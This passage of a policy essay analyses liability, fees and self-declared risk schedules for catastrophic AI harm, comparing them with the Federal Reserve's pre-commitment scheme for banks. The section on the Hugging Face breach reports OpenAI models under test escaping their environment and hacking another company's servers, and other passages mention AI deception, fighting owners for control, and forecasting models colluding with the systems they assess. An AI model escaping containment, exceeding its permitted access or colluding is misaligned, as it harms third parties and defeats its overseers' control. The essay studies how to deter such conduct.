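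Trout would also cap liability, because unlimited liability would be too expensive to insure. The cap would be well above what developers can pay, but Trout doubts that setting it far above $200 billion would make them any more careful. The surcharges in the running example would fit under that cap, but it would be hard to find anyone to provide the cover. If the government guaranteed payment, it would be paying the surcharge to itself.

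Bonds and insurance policies don't help with extinction, because nobody would be alive to lose or collect the money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments can't cover such losses either. Suppose a developer puts its total risk at 1%, and half of that is a risk of extinction. The surcharge matters to it only in the other half, so it declares 0.5%. A developer that believed extinction was certain would do best by declaring zero. To influence extinction risk through money, the law has to charge for something that happens before extinction.

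### Charging for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would have courts add punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals a larger danger. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and, when it can't recruit enough people honestly, deceives or coerces them. Some fall ill and sue. The failure is survivable, but it shows that the system doesn't do what its makers intended, and they couldn't have been sure that it would fail so mildly. The punitive damages would be for the larger catastrophe that they had risked.

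Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets each victim's share of those damages at

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the harm the developer should have expected from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable harms.

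For instance, at $10 million per life, a figure American regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people makes N $80 billion. If the expected compensable harm is $200 million and one patient is owed $1 million, her share is 0.5% of N, or $400 million. If halving injuries like hers would have cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, Weil counts that as an elasticity of 0.2. With an average elasticity of 0.4, her award is halved to $200 million.

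A developer faces the full $80 billion only if near-misses are common enough. If the developer and its insurer can pay $10 billion after each near-miss, the developer must expect eight of them per system. If they could pay $1 trillion, the limit Weil assumed in his original paper, an 8% chance of a single near-miss would be enough. Weil accepts that his proposal fails where near-misses are rare, and would then consider requiring official approval for new systems.

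The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Damages would be

D = (M + H)·F^N,

where H is the harm to victims, and M and F are constants that the law would choose, with M above zero and F above one. Here N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. If H is $40 million, M is $10 million, F is 3 and four conditions apply, damages are $50 million × 81, or $4.05 billion. A fifth condition triples them to $12.15 billion. Hanson would make liability strict and require insurance. He wanted a policy that worked whether or not people thought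 the risk was high, so his formula contains no probability.

In the AXRP interview, Weil says that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that Hanson's formula would do so. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil sees no good reason to weight them equally. Weil's own formula measures the risk more directly, but he concedes that N and the elasticities are very hard to estimate.

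Trout makes four objections to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages for harm that never happened would be unprecedented and might violate constitutional due process. Small harms that correlate with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without all the available information. Finally, companies would receive such a noisy signal that they might spend on lawyers rather than safety.

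Weil partly shares the first worry. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and limit how large they can be relative to compensation. He expects legislatures to adopt his proposal before courts do. A statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the courts. He replies to the third and fourth objections that juries can hear competing experts, and that jury errors do little harm if juries are right on average.

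That reply fails when assets are limited. If the right award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion, a company with $10 billion in assets pays only $6 billion on average. Weil's reply about notice is stronger, and it applies equally to a published surcharge. But courts might still object to the ratio of surcharge to harm. The surcharge in the running example is 4.6 times a $10 billion harm, but it would be 46 times a harm that just reached $1 billion.

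### What a declaration would add

A declaration seems most useful for Weil's proposal. His N depends on what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when it trained or released the system, and a declaration provides an estimate from that time, made without hindsight. But if courts used the declaration to set damages, they would penalise developers for declaring honestly. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer expects to pay, through near-miss cases, $1 trillion times the probability it declared. This would act as a second fee a hundred times as large as the first, and a developer that believes the risk is 1% would declare about 0.01%. Courts would therefore have to estimate N from other evidence, with the declaration used only for the schedule.

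A declaration matters less in Hanson's formula because the court only counts conditions and measures harm. The regulator could lower F for developers that declared a higher risk, but it would then need to charge them a matching fee.

A more promising approach would be to ask developers for the probability of a near-miss and apply the schedule to that. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance of a near-miss within the year, and the scale is $1 billion. It pays a fee of $200 million and owes a surcharge of $1.61 billion if the near-miss happens. It declares truthfully as long as it has at least $2.6 billion left after compensation. Declaring 2% would cost it $281 million more on average than declaring 20%, which is twice what the developer in the running example loses by declaring 0.1% when it believes the risk is 1%. Far more companies could also pay the surcharge.

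The regulator would then know the chance of a near-miss but not the chance of a catastrophe, and developers could reduce one without reducing the other. In this example, a developer would pay up to $192 million for a filter that halved the chance of near-misses, even if it left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his proposal, Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate the warnings but not the danger. He relies on the elasticities to prevent this, because injuries that a company can avoid without becoming safer would bring small punitive awards, but this works only if courts can identify those injuries.

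Developers could also hide near-misses. A developer that expects to conceal half of them would declare 10% instead of 20%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a separate database for anonymous reports. Kaplow and Shavell's reduced fines for confession could apply to near-misses too.

### A breach that a court could judge

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, with some safeguards relaxed. The models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the attacker. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

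Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue (The Indian Express, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). A legal nonprofit did sue OpenAI in California in September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants an order against further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

Under existing law, much of the dispute is over what people at OpenAI knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California statute, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the hacking law behind the suit applies to someone who acts "knowingly", and removing a defence doesn't prove knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI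 knew its agents were out of control. A negligence claim would require proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks this would be difficult to prove, because relaxing the safeguards may have been a reasonable way to test the models. Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, another law professor, expects later plaintiffs to find it easier to show that a breach was foreseeable.

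The Future of Life Institute's model bill imposes strict liability, so these questions about knowledge and care would be irrelevant. Like the California statute, it also rules out the defence that a model acted on its own. The court would mainly have to decide whether OpenAI's models caused the harm and whether the harm was catastrophic. These accounts include no deaths and no damage near $1 billion, so the bill would probably not apply unless the court found a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

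A surcharge for catastrophes would raise the same two questions, plus whether the declaration covered a model still in testing. A scheme that started at release would not have covered this breach. A surcharge for near-misses would also require the court to decide how close the breach came to something worse. Under Hanson's formula, the court would have to decide whether leaving the test environment amounted to fighting the owner for control, whether the models intended to deceive, and whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent. With F at 3, those three answers could change the damages by a factor of 27.

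The model bill has no declaration, fee or surcharge, so the regulator would learn nothing from it in advance. It also doesn't require insurance, although the institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harms that no insurer could cover. Under the bill, a company that could pay only $50 billion would have no financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster from becoming a $500 billion one.

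An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would move in the opposite direction. It would protect developers from liability for similar disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If that protection extended to the surcharge, a developer that expected to qualify would do best to declare zero.

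The Hugging Face case also shows that a court may depend heavily on the developer to establish the cause. OpenAI identified its own models as the source when the victim could not. A company that would owe billions of dollars after such a disclosure might wait for someone else to find out.

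## Mistaken beliefs and other consequences of a high declaration

A developer that could pay everything it owes may still declare the wrong risk because it misjudges its own system. Suppose the real risk in the running example is 1% but the developer believes it is 0.1%. It declares 0.1%, pays a fee of $10 million and expects the surcharge to cost it $69 million on average. The true average is $691 million. The error costs the developer $140 million on average, as much as a deliberate lie would. Unlike a liar, the developer doesn't foresee this loss, so the schedule gives it no reason to declare a different risk.

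### What a mistaken developer will pay to learn

A truthful schedule rewards a developer for resolving its doubts. Suppose a developer thinks its risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. It declares the average, 1%, and expects to pay $560.5 million. If a test could reveal the right figure before the developer declared, it would expect to pay either $79 million or $943 million, which averages $511 million. It would therefore spend up to $49 million on the test. The more confident a developer is in a wrong answer, however, the less it will pay to check it. A developer that is 99% sure its risk is 0.1%, and gives the remaining 1% to a risk of 1%, would spend only about $1.4 million to find out which is right.

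Optimism also weakens the incentive to make the system safer. Halving the risk saves a developer that correctly believes its risk is 1% about $246 million in fee and surcharge. A developer that believes its risk is 0.1% thinks the same work removes only 0.05 percentage points, so it expects to save $36 million, even though its surcharge is larger.

Another truthful schedule would make up for a developer's mistaken belief about its risk. If the surcharge is $100 million divided by the declaration, the truth condition requires a fee that rises by $69 million each time the declaration doubles. Halving the risk then saves every developer $69 million, whatever it believes its risk to be. But a developer with a risk of 0.1% gets the same reward as one that mistakes its 1% risk for 0.1%, although the safer developer's improvement is worth a tenth as much to society. No schedule can treat the two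 differently, because both declare 0.1% and the regulator sees only the declaration.

### Who decides to build

The most optimistic developer expects to pay the least under the scheme and is the most likely to build. Suppose a system would earn $500 million and a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, which the developer must compensate in full. A developer that believes the risk is 1% expects to pay $1.56 billion in compensation, fee and surcharge, so it doesn't build. One that believes the risk is 0.1% expects to pay $179 million, so it builds. If the real risk is 1%, the expected harm to society is $1 billion, twice what the system earns.

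This outcome becomes more likely as more developers consider the project. If five do, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of arriving at the low estimate, there is an 87% chance that at least one builds the system. Every such system on the market would have a declaration of 0.1%, and a regulator that averaged those declarations would conclude that the industry was safe.

Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies the idea to the race to build powerful AI agents, and argues that companies can quickly learn to judge frequent accidents but not rare catastrophes. It adds that technology founders are famously optimistic and that venture capital rewards risky bets on rapid growth. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because the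 chance that someone wrongly judges a dangerous thing safe grows with the number of well-meaning people who can each release it on their own. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

This reasoning predicts the direction of the error but not its size. The fastest developer may also have run the most tests and know the most about its system, so its low estimate could be more accurate than its rivals' high ones. The evidence about founders comes from start-ups in general and may not apply to some of the largest AI developers, which are divisions of old companies.

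### Liability when developers and society disagree

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) work out how such optimism affects liability and taxes. They model one developer that sells licences to an AI system over two periods. Each licence may harm everybody, including people who don't use the system. In the first period, the developer can sell to a limited group and learn from the results. In the second, it either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer takes account of the harm it suffers but ignores the harm to everyone else.

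If the developer and society hold the same beliefs, making the developer pay for all the realised harm it does to others is enough to make it choose testing and release as a planner who cares about everyone would. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less than society expects to lose, so it releases systems that society would want to stop.

In a hypothetical community of 250 people, a developer can sell a licence for $200. Society expects each licence to do $1 of harm to each person and to the developer. The total harm of $251 exceeds the price, so the licence should not be sold. The developer, however, expects only 50 cents of harm to each. It sells because it expects to owe $125 in liability and suffer 50 cents of harm itself, which together come to less than $200.

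A tax charged in advance can be based on society's estimate of the harm instead of the developer's. The correct tax in this example is $250.50, which covers the $250 of harm to others and adds 50 cents because the developer underestimates its own share of the harm. An optimistic developer therefore pays more than a pessimistic one. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, an optimist would feign pessimism, since claiming to expect $1 of harm per person would cut its tax to $250. The correction is trivial in this example but matters more in the testing period. An optimist expects the test to clear its system, so it sees more value in testing and wants to test on more people than society would choose. The right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, so a single tax per licence can't suit all developers.

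Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing followed by an approval decision reaches the optimum. The regulator limits how many people the developer may test on, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants a larger test than the regulator allows, so they all test up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. The policy also works when developers have limited assets, a case in which liability fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

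Two assumptions limit this result. The first is that the tax rises in proportion to the number of licences. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the optimal numbers, and it works as well as the permits do. But such a tax seems to be just a permit system with fines, so this assumption hardly weakens their practical advice. The second assumption, which matters more, is that the developer and society hold different beliefs about the risk and neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. The model also measures welfare by society's beliefs. If a real developer is more optimistic because it has seen better evidence, a regulator that relies on its own estimate will sometimes forbid a system that it should have allowed.

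A truthful schedule avoids feigned pessimism because even a dogmatic optimist expects to pay least by declaring its real belief. But the surcharge is still a liability for realised harm, and an optimist still expects to pay too little of it. If the regulator tried to correct this with an extra tax based on the declared belief, the developer would take that tax into account when choosing its declaration, and feigned pessimism would return. The regulator therefore needs some other instrument to restrain the optimism that the schedule reveals.

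### Asking a panel of experts

Trout would charge developers for the risk that a panel of experts sees instead of the risk that each developer sees. Under his proposal, the government would indemnify developers against disasters too large for insurers. Every developer above some level of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and estimates of how likely they are would come from a regular survey whose respondents would include the developers.

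The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Prelec published in 2004 for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the question is whether systems of a certain size have more than a 1% chance of causing some disaster within five years. On average, respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" scores the logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, and each "no" scores the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13.

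Respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk exceeds 1% expects more people to say "yes" than a sceptic does, so she expects others to underestimate how many will say it. The organisers can also pay her as soon as the survey closes, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe or survive one to be paid. The discounting and limited assets that weaken the surcharge therefore no longer matter much.

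Developers would still want a low estimate, because it lowers their fees. Trout suggests either making the rewards for honesty very large or calculating each developer's fee without that developer's answer. Most respondents should be independent experts, so that everyone expects most answers to be honest. The government would fine collusion heavily and reward people who reported it. It would also forbid participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because participants' predictions have to come from their own knowledge.

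Leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee stops it from lowering that fee, but gives it an incentive to raise its rivals' fees. If the fee is $10 billion times the average probability given by 100 respondents, a developer that adds ten percentage points to its answer raises each rival's fee by $10 million. Trout relies on this rivalry to stop developers from agreeing on low answers, but it could just as well lead them to exaggerate the risk. Using the median instead of the average would reduce this problem. Leaving out the developer's answer also excludes the best-informed opinion, and outside experts may know little about the tests that the developer has run.

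The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, not accuracy, so a panel that shares a mistake earns as much as one that is right. Honest answering is also only one possible equilibrium, and it depends on each respondent expecting enough of the others to be honest. Trout says that the available studies of the method agree with the theory but that it needs more tests. His survey would also need questions about each developer's practices as well as the size of its systems, because a fee based on computing power would do little to reward better safeguards. He makes the same complaint about American nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output.

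### What a high number costs outside the schedule

The panel's respondents, apart from the developers, have little to lose from giving a high number. A developer that declares one may face delays, lose customers and see its share price fall. Let g(d) be the total of these side costs and g′ its slope, the extra cost per unit of declared risk. With k standing for the schedule's $10 billion, the developer now expects to pay

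k·d − p·k·ln d + g(d),

and its cheapest declaration is

d = p·k/(k + g′).

If each declared percentage point costs $1 billion in delay, g′ is $100 billion, because a full unit of probability is 100 points. A developer that believes the risk is 1% then declares about 0.09%, which saves it $760 million compared with an honest declaration. A fall in the share price alone could cost as much as the delay, since $1 billion is only 0.1% of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

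Side costs distort the quadratic schedule even more. The table shows what a developer that believes its risk is 1% would declare under each schedule. The quadratic pair again uses a scale of $100 billion.

| Side cost per declared percentage point | Declaration, logarithmic pair | Declaration, quadratic pair |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.99% | 0.9% |
| $10 million | 0.91% | 0% |
| $100 million | 0.50% | 0% |
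| $1 billion | 0.09% | 0% |

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule behind this difference. For small distortions, the declaration moves by the slope of the side benefit divided by the curvature of the scoring rule. The quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere, so a given side benefit from declaring a lower risk takes the same number of percentage points off every declaration. The logarithmic rule's curvature increases as the risk falls, so the same benefit distorts declarations less at low risks.

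Their paper is about AI systems that state how confident they are before they act, and that gain from approval as well as from accuracy. The researchers ran an experiment with 540 configurations, generating several answers and keeping the one that scored best. It confirmed all five of their predictions, and two other families of models gave similar results. This supports the theory for language models selected by a formula. Companies have lawyers and reputations, and may respond differently.

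The timing of a side cost matters as much as its size. After a catastrophe, plaintiffs might use a high declaration as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Suppose this adds $1 billion to damages for each percentage point declared. The developer thinks it has only a 1% chance of facing that cost, so it declares 0.91%. If the same cost came instead from a delay that was certain and happened before any harm, the developer would declare 0.09%.

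The regulator could try to cancel the side costs. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, trace this approach to Boutilier's work on experts who care about the decisions that follow from their advice. In the example, the regulator would have to pay developers $1 billion for each point they declared. A developer that declared 1% would receive $900 million after paying its fee, which no legislature would accept. The regulator could instead raise the scale of the surcharge to $110 billion, but the developer would then owe $507 billion after a catastrophe. For either remedy, the regulator would also need to know each developer's side costs. If delay costs a rival only $500 million per point, the rival would declare 1.83% under the larger surcharge when it believes 1%.

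Correcting the figure afterwards may not work either. A regulator that knows the formula could multiply every declaration by 11. But if regulators and investors react to the corrected figure, their reaction to each declared point costs the developer 11 times as much, and it declares about 0.009%. The corrected figure is then 0.1%, still a tenth of the developer's real belief. If being thought one percentage point riskier costs a developer more than the $100 million fee for that point, no fixed multiplier can recover its real belief.

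### When the declaration decides permission

Refusal of permission may be the most serious side effect of a high declaration, and it usually depends on a cut-off. Lovén and Tarkoma study this case, and give a regulator that authorises a self-reported risk assessment as an example. In their model, a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy, but the same report also determines the chance of approval. They show that the conflict comes from the regulator's own best policy, which is to approve everyone on the safe side of some risk level and nobody on the other side. Any rule this sharp gives those near the line a reason to misreport.

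Suppose a system is already in limited use, and its developer owes the fee and any surcharge for that use whatever the regulator decides next. Permission for a wider release is worth $100 million to the developer. If the regulator approves declarations of up to 1%, any such developer that believes the risk is between 1% and 2.7% will declare 1%, because the lie costs it less than $100 million.

Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is a stricter cut-off. For a developer that believes the risk is exactly 1%, declaring 0.16% costs $100 million more than declaring 1%, which equals the value of permission. If the regulator approves only declarations of 0.16% or less, developers that believe the risk is 1% or lower will declare low enough to win approval, while those that believe it is higher will tell the truth and forgo approval. The regulator approves the right developers even though some of them lie.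 A gradual rule can do the same if it is steep enough. But under the stricter cut-off, a developer that declares 0.16% may believe the risk is anywhere from 0.16% to 1%, so the declaration is of little use for planning disaster relief.

The regulator needs to know what permission is worth, but not how beliefs vary across the industry. If permission is worth $1 billion, the right cut-off falls to about one in six million, where the surcharge is $156 billion. Lovén and colleagues add that a single cut-off can fail when permission is worth more to some developers than to others, as it surely would be. Charging each approved developer exactly what permission is worth would restore honest declarations but take away all the profit from the release.

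Declarations are even harder to keep honest when a refused system cannot run, because a developer without permission owes no surcharge. A developer that believes its risk is 2% and says so is refused and earns nothing. If it declares 1% instead, it expects to pay $1.02 billion in fee and surcharge, so it will lie about any system that would earn more than that after compensation.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists fixes from earlier research for cases like this, which resemble Savage's example of the geologist. In one, the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the advice. A regulator would then sometimes approve a system that its developer had called dangerous, and the developer would still prefer approval. Scoring a proxy that can be observed before the decision seems more practical. For example, the regulator could ask developers to predict the number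 of serious failures in a compulsory test, because the test takes place whether or not the system is approved. This would show how well a developer understands its system, though a developer that predicts test failures well may still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe.

### Confidentiality and separate permission rules

Keeping declarations confidential would remove the side costs that come from investors, customers and the press, but not those that come from the regulator's response. If investors, customers and the press account for $900 million of the $1 billion per point, and the regulator for $100 million, secrecy raises the declaration from 0.09% to 0.50%. The secret might not last. If a company reported a $100 million fee in its accounts, anyone could calculate its declaration by dividing the fee by $10 billion. Confidentiality also prevents rivals, insurers and independent researchers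 from challenging an implausible number, which is the kind of scrutiny Harberger wanted when he proposed publishing property values.

To get honest declarations, the regulator has to decide on permission without looking at them. Lovén and Tarkoma note that this restores honesty completely, but the declarations are then not used to sort developers. The compulsory tests that Guerreiro and colleagues favour could be used to sort them instead.

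Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes another basis for the decision. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, such as a biological attack that kills at least a million people and in which access to a particular AI system plays a substantial part. If the forecasts rose too high, the developer would have to pause until they fell. To protect trade secrets, the models would run without outside network access and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

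The forecasts would come from models that gain nothing from a low forecast, and the models would use much of the evidence behind a declaration. But a developer that fears a pause has the same reason to hide evidence from the models as to understate its risk, so Abaluck would add audits, civil penalties and criminal liability for concealment. The models might also collude with the systems they assess, so he would use models of different origins and not tell developers which ones.

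The forecasts may also be inaccurate. In Abaluck's own analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than people with a proven record. He would therefore test the models first on frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, and keep human forecasters involved until the models match them. Success on those questions would be only indirect evidence that the models can forecast catastrophes. If a forecast of catastrophe leads to a pause, no one can see whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. Abaluck does not specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, but he says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would call for immediate action.

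Under this arrangement, the declaration would still be useful as a check. If the outside models forecast 1% and the developer declares 0.1%, one of the estimates probably leaves something out, and the regulator could order more tests. But if low declarations lead to more tests, developers also have a reason to declare closer to the outside forecast to avoid them. The regulator would avoid this by choosing some developers for extra tests at random.

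A company could apply the same separation internally. Lovén and colleagues suggest assigning reporting to a separate critic that gains nothing from approval. The critic might be a risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on the release and whose estimate the chief executive can't change. The officer would need to know everything the engineers know. Even then, executives could choose an optimist for the post.

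The regulator's promise to ignore declarations may be as hard to keep as a promise to hold charges fixed for five years, since no official could ignore a declared 20% chance of catastrophe. A more limited promise, for example to act only on declarations above 5%, would be easier to keep. In the example of the wider release worth $100 million, developers that believe the chance is between 5% and 8.5% would then declare 5%. A developer that believes it is 1% could declare 1% without prompting the regulator to act.

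## Where self-declaration with penalties has been tried

In 1995 the US Federal Reserve proposed letting banks declare the most they could lose on trading, and penalising any bank that lost more. Ten large banks then rehearsed the scheme for a year. In Taiwan, from 1954 to 1977, landowners declared what their land was worth, and the government could tax it or buy it at that value. The banks and landowners declared amounts of money instead of probabilities, but like an AI developer, they could save money by declaring a low figure if they accepted the risk of a penalty.

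### The Federal Reserve's pre-commitment approach

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public deposit insurer do. Regulators set a minimum because owners would often prefer to hold less. The Chicago Fed's *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996) reports that actively traded assets grew from 1.3% of the largest commercial banks' assets in 1979 to 13.2% in 1994. Regulators wanted banks to hold capital against those assets too. The Basle Committee, an international group of supervisors, first proposed a fixed capital requirement for each class of asset. Since the requirement was the same for all shares, a bank could switch to riskier shares without holding more capital. The committee's second version, the internal-models approach, relied on each bank's own computer model. The bank estimated the ten-day loss that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding,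 and held at least three times that amount in capital.

Regulators couldn't easily check those models. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) points out that comparing a model with past results often fails to expose one that badly underestimates rare losses. It asked for comments on an alternative, the pre-commitment approach, in which a bank would state how much capital it was setting aside for trading losses over the next period, perhaps three or six months. The bank could base the figure on any model it liked, its traders' judgement and its ability to sell quickly in a falling market. If its cumulative losses over the period exceeded the commitment, it would face a penalty known in advance. It could then choose a new figure for the next period.

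Kupiec and O'Brien (1995), two economists at the Board, supplied the theory in *A pre-commitment approach to capital requirements for market risk*. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, sets out its simplest form, in which a bank pays to hold each dollar of capital and pays a fine on each dollar of loss above its commitment. The bank therefore commits to the loss level whose probability of being exceeded equals the cost of holding a dollar of capital divided by the fine per dollar of excess loss. An AI developer would choose its declaration the same way under an excess-harm surcharge.

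An AI regulator would set both the fee and the surcharge, but a bank regulator sets only the fine. Investors set the cost of capital, which differs between banks. Suppose the fine is one dollar for each dollar of losses above the bank's commitment, and its quarterly trading results are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million. If each dollar of capital costs the bank 1 cent a quarter, it commits $233 million, which its losses have a 1% chance of exceeding. If capital costs it 2 cents, it commits $205 million for the same trading book. The second bank has the same trading risk and less capital to cover it, but a regulator comparing the two figures would think it was safer.

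### Fines, disclosure and the right to waive

The Federal Reserve Board considered several penalties and thought they should grow with the excess loss. It liked fines because everyone could see what they cost, and suggested that insured banks might pay them into the fund that protects depositors. It could also demand extra capital after a breach, or restrict the bank's trading. A restriction would cost the bank profits, and some of its best traders would probably leave.

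Publicity was another possible penalty, since news that a bank had breached a public commitment could lower its share price and raise its borrowing costs. To avoid the embarrassment, some banks might commit more capital than regulators wanted. The Board expected banks to limit this because investors might take a very large commitment as a sign of very risky trading. An AI developer that declares a high probability has the same worry about how its declaration will be read, and for many developers that worry would be much stronger than the fear of a publicized breach.

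The Board wanted banks to be reasonably certain that it would impose the penalties, but it also wanted to be able to suspend them when extreme price movements threatened the whole economy. Otherwise, fines might stop banks from trading just when markets most needed buyers. The Board would not be lenient merely because a penalty was very costly to one bank, but it still asked whether to waive penalties that threatened a bank's survival, and whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive.

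This question matters more for AI, because a catastrophe large enough to trigger the surcharge might also be large enough to make a government lenient. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on the developer's other systems, so a government could be reluctant to bankrupt the developer. A developer that believes its risk is 1% and expects a 50% chance that the government will waive the surcharge will declare 0.5%. The understatement grows if the government is more likely to waive larger surcharges, because lower declarations carry larger surcharges.

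### What the penalty does to a bank's choices

Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, went on to model the whole bank. Its deposits are insured for a flat premium, so depositors don't monitor what it does with their money. If risky trades succeed, the owners keep the profits, and if the bank fails, the insurer pays the depositors. The insurance is therefore worth more to the owners when the bank takes more risk. The penalty counters this incentive. It is in effect a put option that the bank gives the regulator on its trading portfolio, a contract that pays the regulator if the portfolio falls below a set price. The bank chooses that price through its commitment. The more capital it commits, the further the portfolio has to fall before the regulator collects.

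In their numerical examples, with amounts read here as millions of dollars, a bank can take $200 million of insured deposits, keep up to $27 million of its owners' money as capital, and choose among three loans, safe bonds and a portfolio of risky securities. The securities earn only a fair return for their risk, so the bank's main reason to hold them is to exploit the deposit guarantee. One bank, left unregulated, pays out all its capital as dividends and puts $68 million into the securities. The guarantee is then worth $9.4 million to its owners, who pay a premium of $1.9 million for it.

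A fine of one dollar per excess dollar doesn't change this bank's behaviour, though it does reduce the value of the guarantee to $6.0 million. At two dollars the bank gives up the securities and keeps the whole $27 million of capital. It also commits zero, which is the right answer for a bank with no trading risk. Across twelve banks with different lending opportunities, most of the benefit came from the first dollar of the fine:

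| Fine per dollar of excess loss | Value of the guarantee to all twelve banks |
|---|---|
| None | $69.0 million |
| $1 | $21.2 million |
| $2 | $10.7 million |
| $3 | $9.9 million |

Most of what remains at $3 belongs to a few banks that the fine doesn't deter. These banks have few profitable loans to make, which leaves them plenty of insured deposits for risky trades. Kupiec and O'Brien conclude that regulators would have to supervise such banks' trading directly. They also admit that a bank could move its risk-taking from the trading desk to the loan book, which the commitment doesn't cover. Similarly, an AI developer could shift risk to the systems it used internally if the scheme covered only released ones.

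They would have preferred to set a different fine for each bank, since a rate high enough for the worst banks would overcharge others and might discourage useful trading. But a regulator would need to know each bank almost as well as its own managers do, and banks would object to paying different rates based on an official's judgement. They compromised by charging lower rates to banks with more capital relative to their size, because owners with a lot of their own money at risk are less likely to be planning a gamble.

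### Banks near failure

The fine is least effective on the banks that most need deterring. Suppose a bank with $300 million of capital commits to losing no more than $200 million and has already lost $190 million, leaving its owners with $110 million. It can now take a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $150 million. If it wins, the owners have $260 million. If it loses, the bank fails, the owners have nothing, and the $140 million fine goes unpaid. The bet raises the owners' expected wealth from $110 million to $130 million, and a larger fine would not change that.

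A bank with $2 billion of capital would refuse the same bet. It would have to pay the $140 million if it lost, so the bet would lower its owners' expected wealth by $70 million.

Banks raised this problem themselves, according to the Chicago Fed, and the proposal addressed it by admitting only well-capitalised banks. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, thought this restriction left the scheme with little use. He finds that it works only when banks have unlimited capital and can't fail, in which case nobody needs it. This is too harsh a verdict on self-declaration in general, because even a bank that can't fail knows more about its trading than its regulator does, and a disaster fund or a licensing office could use that information. But Dowd's objection is serious for anyone who wants the penalty itself to prevent the disaster.

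A related complaint was that a fine "hits the bank when it is down", in the Chicago Fed's words. A bank with $350 million of capital that commits $200 million and loses $300 million would have $50 million left, too little to pay the $100 million fine. The Chicago Fed replied that many contracts do the same, such as loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower gets into difficulty. That is a reasonable defence of the fine's fairness, since the bank accepted the terms in advance, but the fine could still cause the failure the regulator wanted to prevent.

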